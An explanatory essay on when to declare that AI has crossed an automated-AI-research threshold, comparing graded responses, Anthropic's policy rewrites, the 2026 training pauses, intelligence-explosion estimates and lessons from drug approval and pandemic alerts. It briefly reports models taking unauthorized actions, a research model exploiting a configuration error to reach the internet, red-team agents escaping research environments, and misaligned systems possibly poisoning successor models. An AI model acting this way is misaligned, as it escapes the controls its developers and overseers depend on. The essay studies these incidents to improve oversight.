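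Companies can abuse confidentiality, though. Under the old American chemicals law, companies claimed that some information was confidential in about 95 percent of the notices they filed for new chemicals. A certifier could require a reason for each claim and let an independent reviewer reject weak claims.

Confidential access also has limits that no agreement can remove. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and only the highest would let auditors rule out that a company had deceived them about something important. They think the two highest levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. A certifier who accepted a confidential rebuttal today would still have to trust that the developer hadn't left out experiments that contradicted it.

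## The case for matching each response to its own level of confidence

Whoever carries the burden of proof, a single finding triggers either every duty or none. This works poorly because the duties become worthwhile at quite different probabilities of a crossing. Telling a regulator that a crossing is possible takes some staff time, while halting development could make a developer lose its lead and delay safety research that needs new models. People who favour matching responses to confidence would ask the certifier for a probability and start each response at its own cutoff.

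### A ladder of five responses

The table shows how this could work, using invented figures in an arbitrary unit. The second column is the cost of a response when no threshold has been crossed. The third is the harm the response prevents, minus its cost, when a threshold has been crossed.

| Response | Cost if needless | Net harm prevented if needed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify an authority | 1 | 49 | 2% |
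| Admit outside evaluators | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Tighten security | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Slow training | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| Halt | 400 | 100 | 80% |

At a 40 percent probability of a crossing, the developer would notify the authority, admit evaluators and tighten security, but would not slow training or halt. Its expected loss from mistakes would be 0.6 × (1 + 5 + 40) + 0.4 × (150 + 100), or about 128 units. If one finding triggered all five responses, the break-even probability would be 596 / (596 + 554), or about 52 percent. At 40 percent the developer would then do nothing, and its expected loss would be 0.4 × 554, or about 222 units. Taking all five responses would raise the expected loss to about 358 units.

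The break-even probabilities depend on estimated costs and benefits, so both the probabilities and the order of the responses are open to dispute. Someone who puts the net harm prevented by slowing training at 1,500 units instead of 150 would slow training at a probability of 9 percent, before tightening security. The responses also overlap. Slowing training prevents 300 units of harm before its cost of 150. If tighter security already prevents a third of that harm, the net benefit of slowing falls from 150 units to 50 and its break-even probability rises to 75 percent.

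Some responses also take time to prepare. If new security controls take six months to build, a certifier who sees a 10 percent probability that the threshold has been crossed, but expects that to rise to 30 percent in six months, should start at once, even though 10 percent is below the cutoff for those controls.

Developers can divide the larger responses into smaller ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, the company announced on November 30, 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Dario Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. For a developer that releases a model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 16 percent, while a 90-day wait could double it. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which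 freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Someone who would never accept a halt at a 50 percent probability that a threshold had been crossed might accept either measure. However, Anthropic applies the 14-day wait to every new frontier model and has not tied it to a probability.

### Responses that make sense at almost any probability

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, look for responses at the bottom of the ladder. They write for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. They therefore want any policy to meet five criteria:

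- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

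A policy with little downside if the risk never appears has a break-even probability near zero. If it brings benefits anyway, it is worth adopting even if a crossing is impossible. The table leaves out the downsides covered by the criteria about cautious developers and misuse, which could be large if only one company or country halts.

Fist and colleagues would slow AI research only if its automation passed a threshold at which severe risks were likely. They would then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. For now, they mostly recommend preparation, including more disclosure by developers. They discuss the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, which would require reports about, among other things, an internal model that, unprompted, "has demonstrated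 the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. That wording sets a demanding standard of proof for reporting, one of the least burdensome responses. If less burdensome responses should require less proof, a developer should report well before it has a demonstration.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) proposes options meant to perform well across a range of plausible trajectories. Such options suit a certifier who can't settle on one probability. In the invented figures above, admitting evaluators gains an average of 5 units at a probability of 10 percent, 35 at 40 percent and 65 at 70 percent. A halt loses on average at all three, so the certifier can choose evaluators over a halt without deciding which probability is right. Tightening security loses an average of 20 units at 10 percent but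 gains 40 and 100 at the higher probabilities, so it is a good choice for anyone who can accept a small loss.

The case for tighter security may be stronger than these figures suggest. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents already have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. Tighter security would reduce that danger whether or not AI has doubled the pace of research. They also find that no developer systematically reports how much of its research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas improve its models. Without this information, outsiders have to rely on a developer's own estimate to place it on the ladder.

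### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic moved part of the way towards this approach on February 24, 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced a policy under which the company had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, and the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company therefore separated what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also stopped listing specific controls for future models, which it had found "overly rigid", and asked instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

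Under the new policy, Anthropic must write a risk report every three to six months instead of making a case for each notably more capable model. The report covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significant further risk, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publicly explain how that model changes the analysis. It still has to consider whether it has crossed each threshold, but the answer matters less than before. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, considers it an advantage that a risk report can't block a release, because staff can then write more candidly.

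Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires different degrees of confidence for different duties. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model "could pose" automation or misalignment risks well beyond those it has already analysed. Once it is "plausible" that its models could carry out seriously harmful sabotage, it must describe their capabilities and tendencies and how it monitors them. The security projects and closer monitoring apply once Anthropic determines that it has met the AI research threshold. A commitment to delay development requires "clear evidence" that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. The policy therefore requires more confidence as the response becomes more burdensome. However, it attaches no numbers to these terms, and the evidence needed for a delay is about competitors, not about how likely a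 crossing is.

Anthropic scheduled many of its responses by date. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that accompanies the policy, set targets for the first half of 2026 through mid-2027, because Anthropic thought automated AI research could arrive as early as the start of 2027. Dates are a crude substitute for probabilities, since a threshold can be met before the scheduled response is due. In February, the target for "moving towards" complete logging and monitoring of AI development was January 1, 2027, but Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, 2026.

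### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic has changed its test for dramatic acceleration in AI research twice since the rewrite, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, and in Version 3.4, which took effect in July.

| Version | Amount of progress | Compared with | Further acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Average pace from 2018 to 2024 | Not part of the test |
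| 3.0, February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Pace from 2018 to 2024 | Not part of the test |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "double the rate of progress" | Expected pace without significant AI contributions | "could lead to even greater acceleration" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "double the rate of progress" | Expected pace, and also "the fastest rate of extended progress", both without significant AI contributions | "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

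The April revision made a crossing easier to find by adding a second way to cross, through models that could replace the whole research staff, and by requiring only that AI's role in the doubling be plausible. But it also made a crossing harder to find by moving the test from what a model *could* do to a pace that Anthropic observes or expects. Anthropic described the changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some were substantive.

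The July revision could only make it harder to find that the threshold had been crossed. Suppose a company would expect to gain 10 points a year on some index without AI, its fastest extended pace without AI was 16 points, and it now gains 24. That more than doubles the expected pace, as the April wording required, but the July wording also requires doubling the fastest pace, which would take 32 points. The July wording replaced "could" with "seems likely", so someone who saw a 30 percent chance that the trend would lead to further acceleration could have found that condition met in April but not in July.

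Anthropic changed the wording in July to avoid counting a company whose AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Zinner reports that METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the new wording took effect, though most of the researchers involved lean against that. A threshold that changes as models approach it protects less than a fixed one, even if each change makes sense by itself. Anthropic later declared the threshold crossed under the stricter wording, so the change did not let it avoid a finding altogether, but the April wording might have produced one earlier.

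### Does any line still bind?

Critics of the rewrite worry most about what happens at the highest levels. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In his view, the old safety levels forced Anthropic either to keep a promise that had become burdensome or to admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic judges the strength of its own arguments, and he argues that a company can always convince itself if it wants to badly enough. He also objects that no check has to come before a release, and that the company no longer has to preserve its practical ability to pause.

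These are objections to a ladder whose upper rungs are vague. Mowshowitz also asks for an extra threshold between what Claude Opus 4.6 could do and the start of runaway progress. He cites AI models' guesses that the speed-up in February was between 9 and 30 percent, though he thinks it was probably higher. Since the policy required a doubling, a developer could have sped up substantially without reaching the next rung. A threshold at a 30 percent speed-up, with lighter duties, would fit the approach well.

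Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode takes a harder line. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays his complaints that the rewrite abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk, and that a separate framework created alongside the policy has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or influence, including delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls. Mowshowitz accepts that the losses were substantial. These decisions are evidence of good intentions, but a commitment is most useful when intentions change or when a less careful company adopts the same policy.

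Independent raters have also marked developers down for vague commitments. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024, when an earlier version of the policy replaced some precise commitments with more qualitative ones. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, and rated none of them better than weak. That month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, the best overall grade in its AI Safety Index, but no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

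These ratings predate the 2026 rewrite, and they mostly grade published material, so a company could score badly and still behave well. But SaferAI checks for measurable signs of risk paired with measurable controls that must be in place when a sign reaches a set level, which suggests what a better ladder would contain. A ladder with numerical cutoffs could meet that test, unlike a promise to make a strong argument.

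### Who sets the probability?

A ladder has more cutoffs, so a developer has more opportunities to shade its estimate, but it gains less by staying under each one. In the invented figures, a developer facing a single finding could avoid 596 units of cost by moving its estimate from 53 to 51 percent. On the ladder, the same change would avoid nothing, and moving from 21 to 19 percent would avoid only the 40 units of tighter security. The halt accounts for two-thirds of the total cost, so the temptation is strongest there, and that decision most needs an outside certifier.

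A law could also reduce the temptation by applying the same responses to competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He regards stopping or pausing AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, so he would leave out the halt, at least under present conditions.

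Developers could make their discretion easier to check by publishing which responses start at which probability before they have the evidence. When Anthropic declared its threshold met, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". Earlier that month, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it was considering another update to its policy to preserve human control over development. A developer that later changed a threshold's wording could report results under both the old and new versions for a year. Anthropic publishes a record of the changes with each new version of its policy, so outsiders can see that the threshold has moved, but not whether the move changed the result.

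Developers could also publish their probabilities and let outsiders score them. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A developer that gives 10 percent to something that happens scores 0.81, while one that gives 60 percent scores 0.16. Scoring would expose a developer that was badly wrong over many forecasts, but it would do little about small distortions. If the honest probability is 55 percent and the developer publishes 45 percent to stay below the cutoff for slowing training, its average score worsens by only 0.01, and it would take hundreds of forecasts to distinguish that from bad luck.

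Forecasts also need observable outcomes. Whether AI has doubled the pace of research may never be settled, but a developer could forecast its next model's score on a named benchmark, or the share of research tasks that agents will finish without help six months from now. Outsiders could check either forecast within a year.

Anthropic already does something similar for its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a February goal to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as everyone in its bug-bounty programme combined. The company had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 1, 2027, and reported that it had done so on October 6. To score that forecast, an outsider would need a number in place of "moderate" and someone other than Anthropic to judge whether the company had met the goal.

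## What false alarms and missed crossings cost

The costs in the ladder of responses were invented because nobody has measured the real ones, and the four approaches disagree first of all about those costs. Some evidence bears on their size. OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work several times in 2026, two groups of researchers have estimated how far AI research could accelerate, and medicine has faced the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases for decades.

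### Which costs a developer can undo

| Error | Cost | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Products reach customers late | Mostly, though some customers will have gone elsewhere |
| False alarm | Safety research that needs the newest models slows | Partly, since the work can resume but its results come later |
| False alarm | Less cautious rivals gain ground | Only if the rivals slow down or the developer catches up |
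| False alarm | People believe the next warning less | Slowly |
| Missed crossing | Society has less time to respond | No |
| Missed crossing | A valuable system sits behind weak security | Yes, until someone steals it |
| Missed crossing | Models pass errors to their successors | Only if someone finds the errors |

The argument that a false alarm is easier to undo holds for the first two rows and is weaker for the next two. It also depends on the response, because a needless halt may delay benefits to people outside the company. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such an explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, could bring forward medical cures by years or decades. If a needless halt delayed those cures, the harm to patients who died waiting could not be undone.

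Tornado warnings provide some evidence on how false alarms affect belief. In a 2009 paper, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. False alarms about AI would probably also affect an AI company's staff or legislators, though the effect could be larger or smaller.

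The least familiar harm is that models can pass errors to their successors. Chan and colleagues worry that misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could "poison" the models they help build. People who do less of the research may also lose the expertise to notice these errors. If a company releases a model every 90 days and takes six months to find a problem, it will have two more generations to examine, and it may have used the first to check the second.

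Lost time matters most where defences depend on the physical world. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both proceed at software speed, so a missed crossing might do less harm there if defenders install the fixes.

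### What the 2026 pauses cost

| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and high-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
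| Anthropic, from November | Initial training of the next model | At least six weeks |

The first three pauses followed security incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to poor operational security and to models willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The Russian-language report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) adds that most of the training had resumed by the end of August, while some environments still awaited a manual review or a better monitoring tool. OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Only Anthropic's November delay was a precaution that did not follow an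 incident. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

Press estimates give an upper limit for the cost of idle chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that Astra trained on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour. That is $6 million to $8.4 million a day. If all those chips had stood idle, an 11-day pause would have cost $66 million to $92 million, and a six-week delay $252 million to $353 million.

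In practice, developers find other uses for the chips that a restriction frees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the week after August 7, when the company restricted work on Astra because it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent that week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

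OpenAI presumably gave the chips to Astra because that work was worth more, so the loss was still larger than 2 percent. OpenAI also wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. Some losses continue after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) it monitors. A false alarm that led to permanent monitoring could therefore cause a larger loss over a year than one that led to a short halt.

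Restricting one model after finding a crossing also does little to slow a developer down if its researchers move to a slightly weaker model that still speeds up their work. A halt on all frontier models would prevent that switch but would cost much more. OpenAI itself suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how developers use the computing power that new controls free up.

OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety, so restricting the strongest models delays safety research along with other work. A developer can reduce the delay by choosing what to restart first. When OpenAI moved its work to more secure environments in August, it prioritized safety projects.

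The pauses had benefits that a false alarm would also have brought. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found ways to reach the internet. They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Estimates of the cost of a needless response should subtract the value of fixing such flaws.

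### Ground lost to rivals

The harm from false alarms that developers talk about most is losing ground to competitors. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Anthropic would slow or temporarily pause development if its global competitors verifiably did the same. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar call from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for the whole industry to slow down. If everyone slows at once, nobody loses ground, so a false alarm does much less harm.

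Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. An 11-day pause would use up about a tenth of that lead, a six-week delay about a third, and a four-month halt all of it. The leading companies are probably closer to one another than that, so a developer that halted alone could lose its lead within weeks. Whether this harms the public depends on whether the new leader is less careful.

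The 2026 pauses therefore give a lower bound on the cost of a halt. They were short, they left much of each company's research running, and the developer decided when to restart. None followed a finding that AI had automated AI research. If a developer had to prove it had contained the risk before restarting, a halt might last many months. Companies may also misjudge how often they will need to stop. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

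### How much harm a missed crossing could do

The largest estimates come from people who think that automated AI research could speed itself up. Chan and Winter wrote their paper with 20 others, including Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Infocom, a Greek technology site, the co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in a personal capacity.

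Their argument depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research, better software amounts to more researchers. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and gradually fades if *r* is below 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

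Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast software could improve after full automation. They start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, roughly today's rate. At the average of the three estimates, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, so the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

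This calculation assumes no other obstacles. The 90 percent intervals for *r* in two of the three subfields extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, and acceleration would not last at those values. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some gains that look like better software may have depended on more chips. Experiments may need ever more computing power as models grow, and Chan and colleagues say that the limited data would then rule out an explosion driven by software alone. However, most estimates of *r* could be too low because they leave out improvements made after the initial training.

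*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the process has already begun to sustain itself. The test multiplies three numbers: how much software improves when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when software improves. If the product is above 1, AI progress would keep accelerating even without more people or chips. The paper sets the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

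Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity has been about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when estimates of the benefit were close to zero, and a fourfold gain spread evenly over those points is about 9 percent each. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining seem safer.

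However, the 9 percent is an average, and they think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19 percent, above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold and also came from the last eight points, it would be 9 percent. The data don't show which estimate is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the same analysis, write that gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

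A company can double its pace of research without reaching a self-sustaining loop. If AI gives research a single large boost and ideas then become harder to find, the extra speed fades, and missing the crossing does limited harm. Cunningham and colleagues also think that acceleration is more likely at first in work that computers can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. This would spare much of the economy for a while, but hacking is also work of this kind.

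The cost of a missed crossing is therefore an average over very different outcomes. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit, an ordinary missed crossing costs 2, and a missed crossing that leads to an intelligence explosion costs 100. If 10 percent of missed crossings lead to an explosion, the average miss costs 11.8 units and the break-even probability is about 8 percent. If 1 percent do, the average miss costs about 3 units and the break-even probability is about 25 percent. Two certifiers who agree on every cost could therefore choose very different cutoffs if they disagree about the chance of an explosion.

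Forecasters in a 2025 METR pilot study, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, also disagreed about how likely the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) was to triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) put it at 8 percent. They made those forecasts before most of the rise in agent use at the leading companies.

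### What it costs to wait for confirmation

Suppose AI doubles a company's pace on January 1 and a certifier confirms it on July 1. In those six months, the company makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. It would have made half of that progress anyway, so society has lost six months of preparation time. The table shows how much progress, in months at the old rate, a company makes while the certifier is checking.

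| Time taken to confirm | Pace 1.5 times the old rate | Twice the old rate | Five times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 | 6 | 15 |
| 6 months | 9 | 12 | 30 |
| 12 months | 18 | 24 | 60 |

If Anthropic's pace had doubled, the company would have made 22 weeks of progress at its old pace during METR's eleven-week study. If safeguards then took six months to build, and work on them started only after the study confirmed the doubling, the company would make about 17 months of old-pace progress before they were ready. Starting work on them at the first suspicion would cut that to one year.

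These figures assume a steady pace. With a feedback loop, the same wait does more harm the later it starts. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency doubles about 1.4 times in the first six months after full automation and more than five times between months 11 and 17. A certifier who routinely takes six months to decide could therefore do little harm with a decision begun at full automation but a great deal with one begun 11 months later.

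Waiting can still make sense when better evidence is coming. Suppose a test will settle the question in *t* months, each month of delay in responding to a real crossing does 1 unit of harm, and a needless response does 5. At a 40 percent probability of a crossing, waiting does 0.4 × *t* units of harm on average, while declaring now does 0.6 × 5, or 3 units. The certifier should therefore wait if the test takes less than seven and a half months. At an 80 percent probability, the longest worthwhile wait is about five weeks. If the test will only produce another range that contains the threshold, waiting for it has no benefit.

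### Testing one model after another

Each new model a certifier tests adds another chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 40 percent over ten models and 64 percent over twenty. Repeatedly testing one growing set of data also raises the chance, but by less because the tests share data. The statisticians Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated in 1969 that testing at the 5 percent level after each equal batch of data gives a 14 percent chance of a false alarm over five batches and 19 percent over ten.

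The simplest correction is to make each test stricter. A 0.5 percent false alarm rate per model brings the chance of at least one false alarm over ten models back to about 5 percent. But the stricter test misses more crossings. If the errors follow a bell curve, a test that detects a given crossing 80 percent of the time at the 5 percent level detects it only 46 percent of the time at the 0.5 percent level.

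A rule that presumes a crossing has the reverse problem. If a test wrongly clears 5 percent of the models that have crossed, a developer that submits ten such models has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one cleared. A wrongly cleared model could then become the one its researchers use most.

While working for the American military during the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, improved on the usual method of fixing the number of items to test in advance. In his sequential test, the inspector updates the evidence after every item and stops as soon as it is strong enough in either direction. Applied to a threshold, the test requires an acceptable chance of a false alarm, α, and an acceptable chance of a miss, β. The evaluator declares a crossing once the evidence is (1 − β) / α times as likely if the threshold has been crossed as if it has not,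 and declares no crossing once that ratio falls to β / (1 − α). With both error rates at 5 percent, the two limits are 19 and 1/19.

Wald's sequential test often halves the evidence an inspector needs. Suppose a certifier gets a monthly reading of a company's pace, which has either stayed the same or doubled, and the typical error of a reading is as large as the difference between the two paces. A test of fixed length with 5 percent error rates needs 11 readings. If the pace has doubled, Wald's approximation gives an average of just over five. The average falls below three if the certifier accepts a 20 percent chance of a false alarm. Deciding after three months instead of 11 saves eight months, during which a company at twice the old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in 16.

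Wald's test assumes that the truth stays the same while the evidence comes in, but a company may cross a threshold halfway through. If the certifier has collected a year of evidence against a crossing, that evidence could hide a real change for months. In 1954 E. S. Page, a British statistician, addressed this problem with a method that factories still use to notice when a machine goes wrong. The inspector adds up the evidence for a change and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, which discards old evidence against a change. Such a method will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. The certifier therefore has to choose how often to tolerate one, such as once in five years, and accept the resulting delay in detection.

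### Drug approval

Drug regulators make both kinds of error. They can approve a drug that doesn't work, which exposes patients to side effects without benefit, or reject one that does, which leaves patients with the disease. By convention, the US Food and Drug Administration requires a trial design with at most a 2.5 percent chance of approving a useless drug, whatever the disease.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat estimated the error rate that would minimise total harm for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases. They used American data on the burden of disease to weigh the harm of each kind of error. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no effective treatment, the best rate was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the conventional rate. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly,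 it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the conventional rate was too lax.

Declaring a crossing on weak evidence resembles approving a drug on weak evidence, with the harm from a missed crossing corresponding to the harm from the disease. On this reasoning, a single standard of proof for every threshold would be too strict for some and too lax for others. However, a certifier can't borrow the percentages from Isakov and colleagues, because those are the chances that a useless drug passes its trial, and the break-even formula needs the probability that a crossing has happened given the evidence. Isakov and colleagues could also count deaths and years of disability, whereas the worst harm from a missed crossing has never happened.

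Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. Some companies took many years to run the confirming trials and kept selling the drug in the meantime. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirming trial be under way before approval. A certifier who declares a threshold provisionally crossed has a similar reason to commit to a follow-up study in advance.

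### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an H1N1 influenza pandemic on June 11, 2009, when countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases. The WHO's highest alert level depended on how widely a virus was spreading between people, not on how ill it made them. The declaration met that definition, though the WHO described the pandemic as moderate in severity.

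Governments had based many of their plans on a much deadlier virus, and some had vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared that level. France ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million of them and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger to benefit vaccine makers.

An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, reviewed the episode in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but it criticised the WHO for lacking a consistent and understandable measure of severity, and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers confidential for months, which fed the suspicion. The committee recommended simpler alert phases and a way of assessing severity. It also concluded that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic, so it was hardly arguing that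 the WHO should have waited.

The WHO's trouble in 2009 came from attaching severe responses to a finding about how far a virus had spread. The virus was certainly spreading, so a higher standard of proof would not have helped, but a separate estimate of severity would have. An AI research automation threshold has the same weakness if it measures only pace, because the pace of research can double without doing much harm. Estimating severity separately would let a certifier declare a crossing promptly while saying that the danger was still low.

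### How a standard changes behaviour

In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argues that the choice of a standard of proof should take into account how it affects what people do before any case begins, not only the harm from wrong decisions. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, because more of the people who commit them expect to face a penalty. It also discourages harmless or useful acts that could look like harmful ones. The best standard depends on the size of both effects, and it may be far from "more likely than not".

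The break-even formula takes the certifier's probability as given, but that probability depends partly on how developers respond to the standard. Suppose a missed crossing costs 10 units, a false alarm costs 1, and 20 out of 100 developers cross a threshold. Under a 50 percent cutoff, the certifier misses ten crossings and raises four false alarms, for a total cost of 104 units. At the break-even cutoff of 9 percent, it misses two and raises 30 false alarms, for a total of 50. But if the lower cutoff leads many developers to stop running revealing tests, the certifier might miss eight crossings and raise 40 false alarms, for a total of 120, which is more than under the 50 percent cutoff.

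Developers could also respond in ways that help. A company that expected a crossing to be declared even at low probability might build its safeguards earlier or pay for tests that could clear it. But it might also keep its strongest models out of safety research to avoid looking as if it had crossed. Its response would depend largely on what a declaration triggers. It would have a strong reason to hide a crossing if every declaration led to a halt, but little reason to hide one, and a reason to prepare, if having good safeguards already in place meant few extra duties.

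Kaplow's theory concerns acts that the law wants to discourage, and crossing a threshold isn't necessarily one of them. Policies such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's mostly aim to stop developers from crossing without adequate protection, so the duties they impose should fall most heavily on developers who lack it. A certifier therefore can't settle the standard of proof before deciding on the duties, though this doesn't give a number for the standard.

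### What would narrow the dispute

Developers already have, or could easily collect, much of the evidence that would bring the estimates closer together. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. both ask how companies divide their research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers. These shares indicate how much each input contributes to progress, and so how much faster research would go if AI took over more of the labour.

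Cunningham and colleagues also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would achieve almost nothing, computing power is the bottleneck, and a missed crossing is less likely to lead to runaway progress. If it would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, there is a stronger case for acting before the evidence is conclusive. Managers' estimates may be wrong, so a company could test them by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power, though that would be expensive.

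Measuring the gain per point of capability requires a different experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much a more capable model improves productivity. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones could make such a trial easier. Half of the research teams could get the model when the wait ends and the other half a month later, and an outside evaluator could compare what they achieve.

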